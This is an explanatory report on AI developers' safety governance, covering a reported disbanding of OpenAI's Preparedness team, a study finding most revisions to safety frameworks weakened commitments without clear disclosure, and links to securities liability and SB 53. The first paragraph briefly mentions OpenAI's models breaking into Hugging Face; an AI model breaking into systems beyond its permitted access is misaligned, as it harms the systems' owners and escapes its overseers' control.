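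Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face and while it was preparing for an IPO. Dent (2026) also covered the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. OpenAI denied the report and said that the leaders of its work on cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Whichever account is right, OpenAI still announced its finding about Astra's cyber capabilities on 7 August.

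The evidence on how developers revise their safety policies is more systematic. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced individual commitments through successive versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened, removed or relocated them. For 64 percent of material changes, including additions, the developer's own account of the revision did not say both which commitment had changed and how. Developers left out 70 percent of the weakenings and 52 percent of the strengthenings.

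Zhu's counts don't support the idea that securities liability makes developers more open about their changes. In their own accounts, the listed companies (Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft) omitted or only partly described 109 of 161 material changes, or 68 percent. Anthropic and OpenAI, both private at the time, did so for 126 of 207, or 61 percent. The real gap may be larger, because these counts leave out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a marked-up copy showing every edit. Five companies are too few to prove that liability makes developers less open, and their habits may differ for many other reasons.

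xAI's revision of June 2026 looks more suspicious at first. Its parent, SpaceX, listed that month, and xAI changed, removed or added 44 commitments without publishing any explanation. But xAI had not explained its three earlier revisions either, so the listing doesn't account for its silence.

Publication laws have not yet visibly changed these accounts. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. Zhu found that accounts missed or only partly described 60 percent of changes in the three revisions before that date and 67 percent in the five after it. A developer can comply by explaining in general terms why it changed its framework, without listing the changes. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives. Language models did most of the coding, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

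Some sources suggest that liability discourages developers from reporting risks, but they offer this as an explanation and don't measure the effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* observed that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities, and noted that reporting a risk could invite lawsuits from customers it later harms. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their safeguards work. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) similarly warns that readers may treat a hazard documented in a system card as proof of negligence. Both concerns are mostly about claims by injured people and customers, who could sue even if no developer were publicly traded.

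Shareholder suits over AI are few but increasing. Cooley's *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026) cites a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions filed in 2025, up 7 percent from 2024 and 129 percent from 2023, which implies about 15 suits in 2024 and 7 in 2023. Cooley expects the reports required by new AI laws to give plaintiffs more material to compare with companies' public statements.

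Researchers could eventually compare Anthropic and xAI with developers that did not list in 2026. If those two cut their testing more than any of the other ten developers in Zhu's sample, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 66, because there are 66 ways to choose two companies from twelve. But companies choose when to list, and may do so as their products mature and their testing changes for other reasons. The comparison would also need a measure of testing effort, such as staff hours or attempts per task, which most developers don't publish in a consistent form.
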